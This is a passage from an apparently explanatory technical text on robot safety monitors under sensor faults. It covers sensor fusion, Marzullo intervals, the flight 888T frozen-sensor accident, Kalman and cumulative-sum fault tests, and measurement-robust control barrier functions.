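Having many sensors is not enough, however. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate the highest possible number of faulty sensors, which is three out of eight. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and the exceptions include ordinary designs. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) simulate a vehicle that moves on a flat surface and has eight sensors. For each of two axes, two sensors measure position and two measure speed. If one position sensor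 is faulty, it can disagree with the other one for that axis, and the speed readings cannot show which is right because they do not reveal where the vehicle started. The speed remains certain because the position readings also reveal it. Before the vehicle sets off, its designers can therefore guarantee that it will keep to a speed limit whichever sensor fails, but they cannot guarantee that it will stay within a boundary such as the edge of a landing.

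A monitor may be able to do more once the vehicle has collected some readings. Tan and colleagues corrupted three of the eight sensors so that the readings fitted four different states, only one of them true. Their safety filter chose commands that were safe for all four, without trying to identify the true one, and the simulated vehicle stayed within its limits. This approach works only if some command is safe in every state that fits the readings and no more than three sensors are faulty. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the 2s condition to nonlinear systems, which describe most real robots better, but notes that the required kind of observability can be hard to achieve.

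This research is mainly about deliberate attacks, but its results also cover ordinary faults because they hold no matter what a faulty sensor reports. They hold only if the number of faulty sensors stays within a limit, however, and a common-cause failure, such as a lighting outage, can exceed that limit instantly.

### What a colour camera cannot see

Sensors can also work perfectly and still not measure what a monitor needs to judge safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with safety filters that rely on a world model. A world model is a neural network that compresses observations into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action.

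The first experiment placed a simulated vehicle inside a hot region. The vehicle warmed up while it stayed there, and became unsafe when its heat passed a threshold. Infrared images showed the heat directly, but colour images showed the burn only after the vehicle had left the region. The filter trained on both kinds of image drove the vehicle out before it overheated. The filter trained on colour images alone had learned only to avoid images of damage. The best way to do that was to stay in the hot region, so the filter stopped the vehicle there, and it overheated without ever looking burnt.

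In the hardware experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax was not to exceed 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained world models on 180 recorded lifts, with a colour camera and an infrared camera on the arm's wrist. The control program kept the pan on the hotplate, and the safety filter could replace it with a learned fallback. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, and the filter with only the colour camera lifted it in three of 20.

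The colour-only filter often intervened, but its fallback left the pan where it was. In one recorded lift, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. A third filter also received only colour images when in use, but its world model had to reconstruct infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, which supports the idea that the colour-only filter's fallback had learned the wrong action. Training with infrared images had taught the third filter to lift the pan, but it still could not estimate the temperature well, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras.

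To measure what the images left out, Kim and colleagues used mutual information. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the image. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the image, and H(Y|X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The fraction of uncertainty that the image removes is

[H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y)

For the wax, this fraction was 0.221 with colour images, 0.801 with infrared and 0.853 with both. The difference looked much smaller in ordinary accuracy, because most of the images were safe and a classifier could score well by rarely predicting danger. A simple classifier labelled 87 percent of colour images and 96.9 percent of infrared images correctly. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, accuracy with colour images fell to 62.6 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

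The fractions are estimates, and the method tends to underestimate them. They also come from only 40 recordings, a tenth of which Kim and colleagues kept for the final evaluation. In the simulated task, the estimate was 0.903 for both cameras together and 0.909 for infrared alone. Adding a camera cannot remove information, so this difference is an estimation error. Such errors are much too small to explain the gap between 0.221 and 0.801.

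In a second hardware task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent a spill. The colour camera clearly showed a spill once it had happened, but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues adjusted each filter to allow about 12 percent of spills, and ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

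| Sensors | Allowed a spill, bottle full | Stopped a harmless pour, bottle empty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The two-point bound explains the first row. Full and empty bottles look almost the same from outside, so the total variation distance between their images is close to 0 and the sum must be close to 1. Adjusting the alarm threshold can only move errors from one column to the other. The touch sensor in the robot's finger reduced the sum because it supplied information about the bottle's contents.

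### What the monitor throws away

A robot can also lose information after receiving it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent state, every monitor that relies on that latent state is wrong about at least one of them.

Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block to a goal. The block was visible to the camera, but the world model had learned only to predict what would happen next in the recordings, and its latent state retained almost nothing about the block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter using this latent state rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it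 in both scenes of the other 116, so it made exactly one error per pair.

Training the world model to also predict safety helped only a little, and its filter was right about both scenes in 10 percent of pairs. A separate neural network that learned only from safety labels was right about both in 86 percent. It received the same images, so they already contained the information it needed, and no network could recover what the camera had not recorded.

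The overall miss rate barely showed the problem. Mootz and colleagues set every filter to allow about 2 percent of dangerous actions. The filter that could not detect the block met this target because most dangers in the maze came from the walls, and it needed only the ball's position to avoid those. But it allowed 15.3 percent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 2.9 percent for the filter with the separate network. The filter with the separate network also blocked fewer safe actions, 16 percent compared with 30.

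Mootz and colleagues also prove how many safe actions a monitor must block to catch every dangerous one in a set of recordings. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider monitors that give one verdict per cell. To catch every dangerous action, such a monitor must block every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in that cell. This meant blocking at least 96 percent of safe actions for the original world model and at least 44 percent for the separate network. These percentages fall as the cells get smaller. They are useful mainly for comparing latent states before anyone builds a filter on them.

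### Why most alarms are false when catastrophes are rare

If catastrophic actions are rare, most of the actions a monitor blocks will be safe, even if its error rates are low. Suppose that one proposed action in 100,000 is catastrophic, and that the monitor misses 1 percent of catastrophic actions and blocks 1 percent of safe ones. In ten million proposals, which take a little under 12 days at ten a second, it would on average block 99 catastrophic actions and about 100,000 safe ones, and miss one catastrophic action.

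| Proposed action | Number | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Safe | 9,999,900 | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Of the 100,098 blocks, only 99 are correct, or about one in a thousand. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are catastrophic, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Reducing the miss rate to zero would hardly change the share of blocks that are correct. For that share to reach half, the false-block rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the rate of catastrophic proposals.

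The monitor is still useful, because it reduces the number of catastrophes from 100 to one. If each false block delays the robot by a second, the false blocks take up about a tenth of its time, which may be acceptable. They are a bigger problem for an engineer reviewing the blocks, who would have to look at about a thousand of them to find one real danger and could easily conclude from experience that the monitor is always wrong.

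One miss every 12 days is also far too many for an outcome that must not happen even once. The average doesn't predict when the misses will happen. A monitor might work well for months, then miss every catastrophic action from the time its sensor freezes until someone notices.

### What an assumption can buy

All these limits apply to any monitor, however much data or computing power it has. A no-free-lunch theorem gives a similar result for robots that learn from corrupted rewards. But the limits are severe only where two states can produce the same sensor readings, and designers can often justify an assumption that rules out some of those cases.

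Suppose the range sensor's error never exceeded 10 cm. Any reading of 30 cm or more would then prove that the robot was at least 20 cm from the edge. A monitor that blocked forward actions whenever the reading was below 30 cm would never miss an unsafe action because of a sensor error, although it would block some safe actions as far as 40 cm from the edge. The 2s condition provides the same kind of guarantee, but its assumption is about the number of faulty sensors rather than the size of the error. Learned monitors usually rely on the assumption that future situations will resemble the recorded ones.

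Each guarantee fails if its assumption is false. About one in 44 readings from the range sensor on the landing is too long by more than the assumed limit of 10 cm, so the monitor with the 30 cm threshold would still miss occasionally. The robot also cannot check that limit using the range sensor alone. Somebody has to compare the readings with distances measured another way, such as with a tape measure, and the result applies only to the floors, temperatures and lighting they tested.

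## Checking sensors against each other and against a model

While the robot is driving, a second range sensor can partly replace the tape measure as a check on the first. If the two disagree, the monitor can stop the robot without knowing which is wrong. With a third sensor, the monitor can take a majority vote and let the robot keep driving.

Healthy sensors rarely agree exactly, so the monitor needs a tolerance. Each range sensor on the landing has noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. To raise a false alarm in only one comparison in 1,000, the monitor has to tolerate differences of up to 23 cm. The robot covers 20 cm in one forward action, so one of the sensors could be wrong by that much without setting off the alarm.

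The simplest vote among three sensors takes the middle reading. If one sensor is faulty, the middle reading still lies within the range of the two healthy readings, however extreme the faulty value is. Two faulty sensors can make the middle reading wrong, as the 2s-sensor condition implies.

### Marzullo's intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) replaces each reading with an interval wide enough to contain the true value if the sensor is healthy. Suppose at most f of n sensors are faulty. The fused interval runs from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least n − f of the intervals. It must contain the true value, because at least n − f sensors are healthy and the true value lies in all of their intervals.

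Suppose the staircase robot is 30 cm from the edge and has three range sensors, each with an interval that extends 10 cm on either side of its reading. Sensor A reads 34 cm, sensor B reads 27 cm, and sensor C has frozen. The monitor assumes that at most one sensor is faulty, so it looks for values that lie in at least two intervals.

| C frozen at | Interval of A | Interval of B | Interval of C | Fused interval |
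|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 24 to 44 | 17 to 37 | 70 to 90 | 24 to 37 |
| 50 cm | 24 to 44 | 17 to 37 | 40 to 60 | 24 to 44 |

When C is frozen at 80 cm, its interval lies entirely outside the fused one, so C must be faulty. When C is frozen at 50 cm, its interval overlaps A's between 40 and 44 cm. The true distance could be in that overlap, which would make B the faulty sensor, so the monitor can't tell whether B or C is faulty. The fused interval also includes the values from 37 to 40 cm. The true distance can't be there, because those values lie in only one sensor's interval, but Marzullo's method keeps them so that the result is a single interval.

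A safety rule written for one number needs rewriting for an interval. On the landing, the monitor should allow a forward action only if every value in the interval is at least 20 cm. It would allow the action in both rows of the table. Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve on a pressure vessel, which should open if any value in the interval is above the limit. The valve will sometimes open unnecessarily, but failing to open when the pressure is too high could cause an explosion.

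The fused interval is useful only if it is narrow enough. Marzullo proves that when fewer than half the sensors are faulty, it is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest of the original intervals. With three sensors and one fault, that is the widest of the three, which could belong to the faulty sensor. If a faulty sensor can produce an interval of any width, more than 3f sensors are needed to guarantee that the fused interval is no wider than some healthy sensor's. When half or more of the sensors may be faulty, the fused interval can be wider than any of the originals.

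| What a faulty sensor may do | Sensors for one fault | Sensors for two faults | Sensors for f faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail in a way the robot always notices | 2 | 3 | f + 1 |
| Give a wrong interval of normal width | 3 | 5 | 2f + 1 |
| Give a wrong interval of any width | 4 | 7 | 3f + 1 |

*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors and found that Marzullo's method performed well when no more than a third of them were faulty, which agrees with the last row.

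Noise makes it hard to choose how wide the intervals should be. About one healthy reading in 22 on the landing is off by more than 10 cm. With three healthy sensors, two or more of the intervals would exclude the true distance about once in 166 rounds of readings, or every 17 seconds at ten rounds a second. Extending the intervals from 10 cm to 20 cm either side would reduce this to about once in three months. However, if all three sensors read the same distance, the monitor would then block every forward action when that distance was below 40 cm.

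### Flight 888T

Marzullo assumes that the sensors fail independently, but in 2008 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an airliner failed within about two minutes of each other, for the same reason.

The aircraft was an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany. On 27 November it took off from Perpignan in France as flight 888T, for checks before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. An angle-of-attack sensor has a small vane that lines up with the oncoming air, and the vane's angle indicates how close the wings are to stalling. In *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, established that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and did not move again during the flight.

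*Hands across the sea*, by two of the bureau's investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), traces the fault to a rinse three days earlier. Workers washed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got inside and later froze. Albright, who reproduces long extracts from the bureau's final report, gives the recorded angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both were normal for level cruising, and the aircraft's fault monitoring gave no warning.

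About 40 minutes later, the pilots slowed the aircraft to check the automatic protections that should keep it from stalling. The protections never activated because two of the sensors were frozen at a cruising angle. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning, but the pilots lost control, and all seven people on board died. The pilots' handling of the check also contributed to the accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation, they improvised it at about 4,000 feet, although the manual called for at least 10,000. They also did not correct the horizontal stabiliser, which had moved to full nose-up as the aircraft slowed.

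A majority vote would have made matters worse. The frozen sensors agreed to within half a degree, so the vote would have treated the third sensor's correct reading as the fault. Marzullo's method with f = 1 would have failed in the same way, because the fused interval would have settled around the frozen values.

### Common-cause failures

The rinse led to a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Reliability engineers often estimate the risk with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures come from causes that disable all the sensors at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each sensor fails silently with probability q on a given day, a vote among three sensors fails with a probability of about

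βq + 3(1 − β)²q²

The βq term is the chance of a shared failure, and the other term is the chance that two sensors fail separately on the same day. For q = 0.001, the table gives the number of days in a million on which the majority is wrong or may be wrong.

| Sensors | All failures independent | β = 1 percent | β = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 102 |
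| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |

If all failures were independent, going from three sensors to five would reduce the risk 300-fold. With β at 10 percent, the two extra sensors make almost no difference, and only reducing β can lower the risk substantially. On the landing, that could mean adding a bumper switch or a downward-pointing contact wheel, which would still work in dust that blinds every optical range sensor.

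The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every sensor or none, whereas flight 888T lost two sensors out of three. β also has to come from failure records or expert judgement, and a new robot has few records.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that shares its cameras with the policy it supervises. Suppose the policy's inputs fail silently on one day in 1,000, and so do the monitor's. If the failures were independent, both sets of inputs would fail on the same day about once in a million days. If half of the failures occur in a shared camera, both fail about once in 2,000 days, which is 500 times as often. Giving the monitor its own camera helps, but if the two cameras share a mount and a lamp, β might still be 10 percent, and both would fail about once in 10,000 days.

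Separate cameras are also not enough if the software that processes their images makes the same mistakes. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of two image classifiers trained on similar data. If both give an object the same wrong label, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

### Comparing readings with a prediction

One check on flight 888T did detect the problem. The aircraft calculated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The ice that froze the angle-of-attack sensors did not affect the second calculation, so the two figures diverged. A message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but the pilots did not notice it.

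A robot can make a similar check by predicting what its sensors should read. Marzullo does this for a model train, calculating its position from its starting point and the commands it has received. He calls the result a model sensor and uses it to catch some faults in the sensors along the track. The model sensor is very accurate at first, and if it is wrong, either the control program or the description of the train is wrong.

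The standard tool for combining predictions with readings is the Kalman filter, which also keeps track of how uncertain each of them is. In the earlier example, the staircase robot predicted a distance of 40 cm and its range sensor read 46 cm. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 cm, the filter takes these steps:

1. It calculates the residual ν, the reading minus the prediction: 46 − 40 = 6 cm.
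2. It calculates the variance S that the residual should have, by adding the variance of the prediction to that of the sensor: 3² + 5² = 34. The residual should therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.8 cm.
3. It calculates the gain K, the share of the residual to believe: 9/34, or about 0.26.
4. It corrects the prediction by that share: 40 + 0.26 × 6 = 41.6 cm.
5. It reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − K) × 9, or about 6.6, and adds some uncertainty back when the robot next moves.

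The residual is useful for finding faults because the filter also calculates how large it should be. The test quantity is ν²/S, which here is 36/34, or about 1.1. If the sensor is healthy, the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, a monitor that raises an alarm when this quantity exceeds 10.8 has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 readings.

With several sensors, ν is a list of residuals and S is a covariance matrix, which also records how the residuals tend to vary together. The test quantity becomes

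νᵀS⁻¹ν

Suppose the robot has two range sensors. An error in the prediction shifts both residuals in the same direction, so two residuals of +14 cm give a value of 9.1, which is below the two-sensor threshold of 13.8. Residuals of +14 and −14 cm give 15.7 and raise an alarm, because an error in the prediction can't make the sensors disagree with each other.

Even under good conditions, the test is not very sensitive. If the prediction were almost perfect, one sensor's residual would have a standard deviation of 5 cm, all from the sensor's noise, and the threshold would correspond to a residual of about 16.5 cm. An error of exactly that size would raise an alarm at the first reading only about half the time, because noise is as likely to reduce the residual as to increase it.

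At ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent also gives about 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one a day would require raising the alarm threshold to a residual of about 24 cm. Requiring two alarms in a row instead would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours, but it would delay the response by a tenth of a second and let through any spike that lasts for a single reading.

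The test detects a range sensor that freezes at 50 cm while the robot drives forward 20 cm. The robot predicts 30 cm, so the residual is 20 cm, which is enough to trigger an alarm. But if the robot stands still, the prediction also stays at 50 cm, and the fault goes undetected until the robot moves.

### Slow drifts and cumulative sums

The residual test misses a slow drift because the filter follows it. Each wrong reading pulls the estimate slightly towards it, and the next prediction starts from that estimate. If the reading drifts by c per step and the gain is K, the average residual settles at c/K, however far the estimate has moved from the truth.

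Suppose the range sensor drifts by 3 cm a second, or 0.3 cm per reading, and the gain stays at 0.26. The average residual is then only about 1.1 cm, too small to stand out from the noise of 5.8 cm. After ten seconds the estimate is almost 30 cm too long, but the alarm goes off about once in 800 readings, hardly more often than the once in 1,000 expected with a healthy sensor.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for small residuals that keep pointing the same way. After each reading, the monitor updates a running total:

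new total = max(0, old total + ν/√S − κ)

The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. Noise is as often negative as positive, so the allowance κ keeps pulling a healthy sensor's total back towards zero. If drift raises the average of ν/√S above κ, the total tends to grow. A second total, with the sign of ν reversed, catches errors in the other direction.

To catch the drift of 3 cm a second, designers could set κ to 0.1 and h to about 17.9, which keeps the average interval between false alarms at 1,000 readings. The test would then detect the drift after about 15 seconds on average. This is much better than the residual test, but by then the estimate would be about 44 cm too long, and the robot could have driven over the edge.

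Detection is faster if the faulty sensor cannot influence the prediction. For example, the robot could predict its distance using only its wheel measurements and compare each sensor reading with that prediction. The table gives the average time to an alarm after the sensor suddenly acquires a constant error, when the wheel-based predictions are accurate and the residual has a standard deviation of 5 cm. Both tests have one false alarm per 1,000 readings, and the cumulative-sum test uses κ = 0.5 and h = 5.75.

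| Constant error | Residual test | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 37 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 5 cm | 9 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 cm | 1 second | 0.4 seconds |
| 20 cm | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The cumulative-sum test detects small errors much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so it makes sense for a monitor to run both tests. But a prediction based on the wheels alone gets worse as small slips add up, and after a few minutes it may be less accurate than the sensor it is supposed to check.

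### Which part is faulty?

A large residual can come from wheel slip rather than a sensor fault. Antonante and colleagues distinguish fault detection (deciding whether anything is wrong) from fault identification (working out what is wrong). Detection is enough if the robot can safely stop, but if it has to keep going, it also needs identification to determine which readings it can still use. Some safety filters try to identify what is wrong by running a separate Kalman filter for each possible fault.

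Antonante and colleagues' method starts from which tests passed and which failed. Suppose the staircase robot compares each pair among range sensor A, range sensor B and a prediction from its wheels. A disagrees with both of the others, which agree with each other. A fault in A alone would explain this. B and the wheel prediction could also both be wrong by the same amount, but that requires two faults, so a program that looks for the smallest set of faults identifies A as faulty.

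A system is κ-diagnosable if this kind of reasoning always identifies the faults correctly when there are at most κ of them. (This κ is unrelated to the allowance in the cumulative-sum test.) *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) had adapted the idea from research on computers with many processors that test one another. In the later paper, when tests compare two items and may pass if both are wrong, κ-diagnosability requires at least 2κ + 1 possible faults in the system (the familiar majority limit) and enough tests linking the items.

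Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately with lidar, a camera and radar, then combines the results. The monitor considered 16 possible faults, such as a missed obstacle or a position off by more than 2.5 metres. It ran 18 tests, three for each pair of outputs. How many simultaneous faults it could be sure of identifying depended on how far its designers could trust the tests:

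| Assumption about each test | Faults always identified |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever anything it checks is faulty | Up to 5 |
| It may pass if everything it checks is faulty | Up to 3 |
| It may pass whenever anything it checks is faulty | 0 |

All three assumptions rule out false alarms. The last one is the easiest to satisfy in practice, and it removes the guarantee completely.

Even without a guarantee, a monitor can estimate the most likely faults. Antonante and colleagues trained a probabilistic model to do this on driving scenarios that included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and an overturned lorry. They compared it with the smallest-set method and two simple rules. One rule marked everything covered by a failed test as faulty, and the other marked only the part that the designers had ranked as less reliable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers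 on 165 test samples.

| Method | Identifying each fault | Detecting whether there is any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1 | 89.1 |
| Blame the less reliable part | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| Blame everything | 84.9 | 89.1 |

The probabilistic model identified faults best, though only by about one percentage point. Its score is also inflated, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. It found 67 percent of the faults that were present, and 85 percent of those it reported were real. It did worse than the other methods at detection because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. For a monitor that only has to determine whether the robot should stop, raising an alarm at any failed test is simpler and was more accurate here.

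In another simulated scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and this disagreement raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. Antonante and colleagues calculate that the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. But for a few metres in the original run, the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it. With no disagreement between the two, the alarm stopped while the car was still heading for the deer.

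### Learned fault detection

Kalman filters and hand-written tests both need an engineer to specify normal behaviour. This is difficult for a walking robot because its joint angles, speeds and foot contacts change throughout each stride. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns normal behaviour from recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The monitor needs only the walking policy's inputs and outputs, so it could in principle supervise a policy whose internal workings are secret.

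The monitor uses a simple model to predict the policy's joint commands. The model represents each command as a regular gait plus a correction, and the correction as a sum of contributions from individual sensor readings. When a correction is abnormal for that point in the stride, the monitor adds up how much each sensor contributed to the abnormality and identifies the one with the highest total as faulty. It then replaces that sensor's reading with the normal value for that point in the stride, or subtracts an estimated bias from it. In one example, an offset in the sensor on a rear thigh joint made the robot drift sideways. The robot walked properly in three of 16 attempts without the repair and in all 16 with it.

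Ziegler and colleagues tested 37 faults, including offsets, drifts, dropouts and stuck values. When the monitor knew that there was a fault and could study 16 recordings of it, it named the right sensor for 27 of them. They then measured how often the robot kept to its commanded speed and direction for 20 seconds, over 640 attempts with 20 of the faults:

| Repair | Successful attempts out of 640 |
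|---|---|
| None | 259 |
| Monitor detects and diagnoses the fault during the attempt | 382 |
| Monitor has diagnosed the fault beforehand | 429 |
| Monitor is told which sensor is faulty | 451 |

The robot failed in 189 attempts even with the right sensor identified, so better diagnosis alone would not have solved the problem. The results are also somewhat inflated, because Ziegler and colleagues chose ten of the faults after seeing how an early version of the monitor performed on them. For the nine of these that they tried to repair, successes with the faults diagnosed beforehand rose from 92 to 219 out of 288. For the other eleven faults, they rose from 167 to 210 out of 352.

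When the monitor had to detect faults itself, it raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty attempts and in none of 64 fault-free ones, some of which included a hard push. Sixty-four attempts are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because the true rate could be as high as 5.7 percent per attempt, or about ten false alarms an hour.

The monitor also could not raise an alarm until about 5.5 seconds into an attempt, although every fault was present from the start. In that time, the staircase robot would travel about 2.7 metres, most of the length of the landing. Almost all the alarms came at the earliest possible moment, so a shorter waiting period might produce them sooner, though perhaps with more false alarms.

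A model that predicts normal behaviour well may still be poor at finding faults. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a more conventional model, built from decision trees, which predicted the policy's commands with nearly the same accuracy as theirs. It identified the right sensor for only five of the 37 faults, and repairs based on its results brought no clear improvement.

Learned detectors can also look for mechanical damage. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes one that uses the position, speed and motor currents of each leg to find a faulty limb. A jammed leg and a faulty position sensor can both make the reported position differ from the expected one. Motor current may help to tell them apart, because a motor pushing against a jammed joint usually draws more current than one moving freely.

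## Safety filters that leave a margin for sensor error

A robot's position estimate can be wrong for several seconds before a fault test raises an alarm. In the earlier example, a residual test took about nine seconds to detect that a range sensor was reading 5 cm too long. A safety filter can protect the robot during that time by keeping it far enough from danger that the error doesn't matter.

### Control barrier functions

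Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which computes a number h from the robot's state. The value of h is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For the staircase robot, h could be the distance to the edge minus a required clearance of 0.10 m. When the robot is 0.50 m from the edge, h is 0.40 m.

Braking only when h reaches zero would be too late for a moving robot, so the filter limits how fast h may fall:

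rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The designers choose the rate constant α. With α at 1 per second, h may fall at no more than 0.40 m/s when the robot is 0.50 m from the edge. When the robot drives straight toward the edge, h falls at the robot's speed, so the speed limit is 0.40 m/s. At 0.30 m the limit is 0.20 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit loses about 63 percent of its remaining h every second, but h never reaches zero.

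For most robots, the rate of change of h has two parts:

rate of change of h = a(x) + b(x) × u

Here x is the state and u is the command. The term a(x) is the change that would happen without any command, for example because the robot is already rolling, and b(x) is the effect of each unit of command. The condition then becomes

a(x) + b(x) × u + αh(x) ≥ 0

The filter picks the command that meets this condition and is closest to the proposed one. At 0.50 m from the edge, it leaves a proposed 0.30 m/s unchanged and reduces a proposed 0.50 m/s to 0.40 m/s. In an experiment in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a filter of this kind had to keep a Segway-type robot within 15 degrees of upright. The robot stayed up when someone kicked it, and fell over when the filter was off.

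The guarantee applies to the true state, but the robot can only calculate h from its estimate of that state. Suppose the range sensor reads 15 cm too long, so the robot estimates 0.50 m to the edge when the true distance is 0.35 m. The filter permits 0.40 m/s and reduces the limit as the estimate falls. It would bring the robot to rest at an estimated 0.10 m from the edge, when its true position is 5 cm past it. A robot driving at the limit goes over the edge after about 2.1 seconds, even though the filter's condition holds for the estimate the whole time.

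### Allowing for every possible state

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require the command to meet the condition in every state that the robot could be in. They assume that the true state x is never further than ε from the estimate x̂. There are infinitely many states within that distance, so they derive a stricter condition that the filter can check at the estimate alone:

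1. Find how quickly each term of the condition can change as the state changes. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the largest changes in a(x), αh(x) and b(x) per unit of distance between two states.
2. Moving from the estimate to the true state can therefore reduce the left side of the condition by at most ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|).
3. Require the left side, calculated at the estimate, to be at least that large:

a(x̂) + b(x̂) × u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|)

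Any command that passes this test also meets the original condition at the true state. The |u| term makes the test harder for large commands to pass, because an error in a command's estimated effect matters more when the command is large.

On the landing, most of this drops out. The robot does not move without a command, and driving at a given speed brings the edge closer at that speed wherever the robot is, so L₁ and L₃ are zero. The term αh changes by 1 m/s for each metre, so L₂ is 1 per second. With an estimated distance of 0.50 m and an error bound of 0.15 m, the condition is

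speed ≤ 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 m/s

If the sensor reads 15 cm too long, the robot now stops 10 cm from the edge, as its designers intended. The drawback is that a robot with an accurate sensor stops 25 cm from the edge and cannot use the last 15 cm of safe floor.

The proof assumes that the designers know the error bound and the three rates of change, which Dean and colleagues estimated for their tests by comparing neighbouring points on a grid. It also assumes that each reading corresponds to exactly one state, which rules out a frozen sensor and the colour camera that could not detect how hot the wax was. Finally, it assumes no limit on the strength of the robot's motors. If the error bound is too large, there may be no command that passes the test. Dean and colleagues suggest letting the filter break the condition at a heavy penalty in such cases, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

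Two simulations tested the filter on a Segway that had to stay nearly upright. In the first, the measured tilt was wrong by a constant amount. In the second, a program trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from camera images. In both, the standard filter let the Segway leave its safe range and the robust filter did not. With the robust filter, the largest error in the camera simulation was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so part of that success came from luck or spare margin rather than from the theorem's guarantee.

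*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first test on hardware. A Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line it was not allowed to cross, and estimated its position with a camera. Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's estimates with those from a motion-capture system and set the error bound at 0.4 m. With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed behind the line.

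A Segway cannot stop immediately, because it has to lean back first. Cosner and colleagues therefore kept it in states from which a simple backup controller could bring it safely to rest. They did not prove that a command meeting all the robust conditions would always exist. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that such a command always exists for robots with limited motor power, as long as the state estimate stays inside a suitably reduced region.

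### A frozen sensor

Suppose the range sensor freezes at 0.50 m just as the robot reaches that distance from the edge. The filter keeps permitting 0.25 m/s. After 0.6 seconds the robot is 0.35 m from the edge and the error has reached the 0.15 m bound, beyond which the guarantee no longer holds. The robot has used up its clearance after 1.6 seconds and reaches the edge after 2 seconds. Without the margin, it would have driven at 0.40 m/s and reached the edge after 1.25 seconds, 0.75 seconds sooner.

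Noise is much less of a problem. A healthy reading is more than 15 cm too long only about once in 740 readings, and one such reading raises the speed limit for only a tenth of a second. If it is 20 cm too long, the robot travels about 5 mm further than it should. An error that persists is far more dangerous because the robot keeps acting on it.

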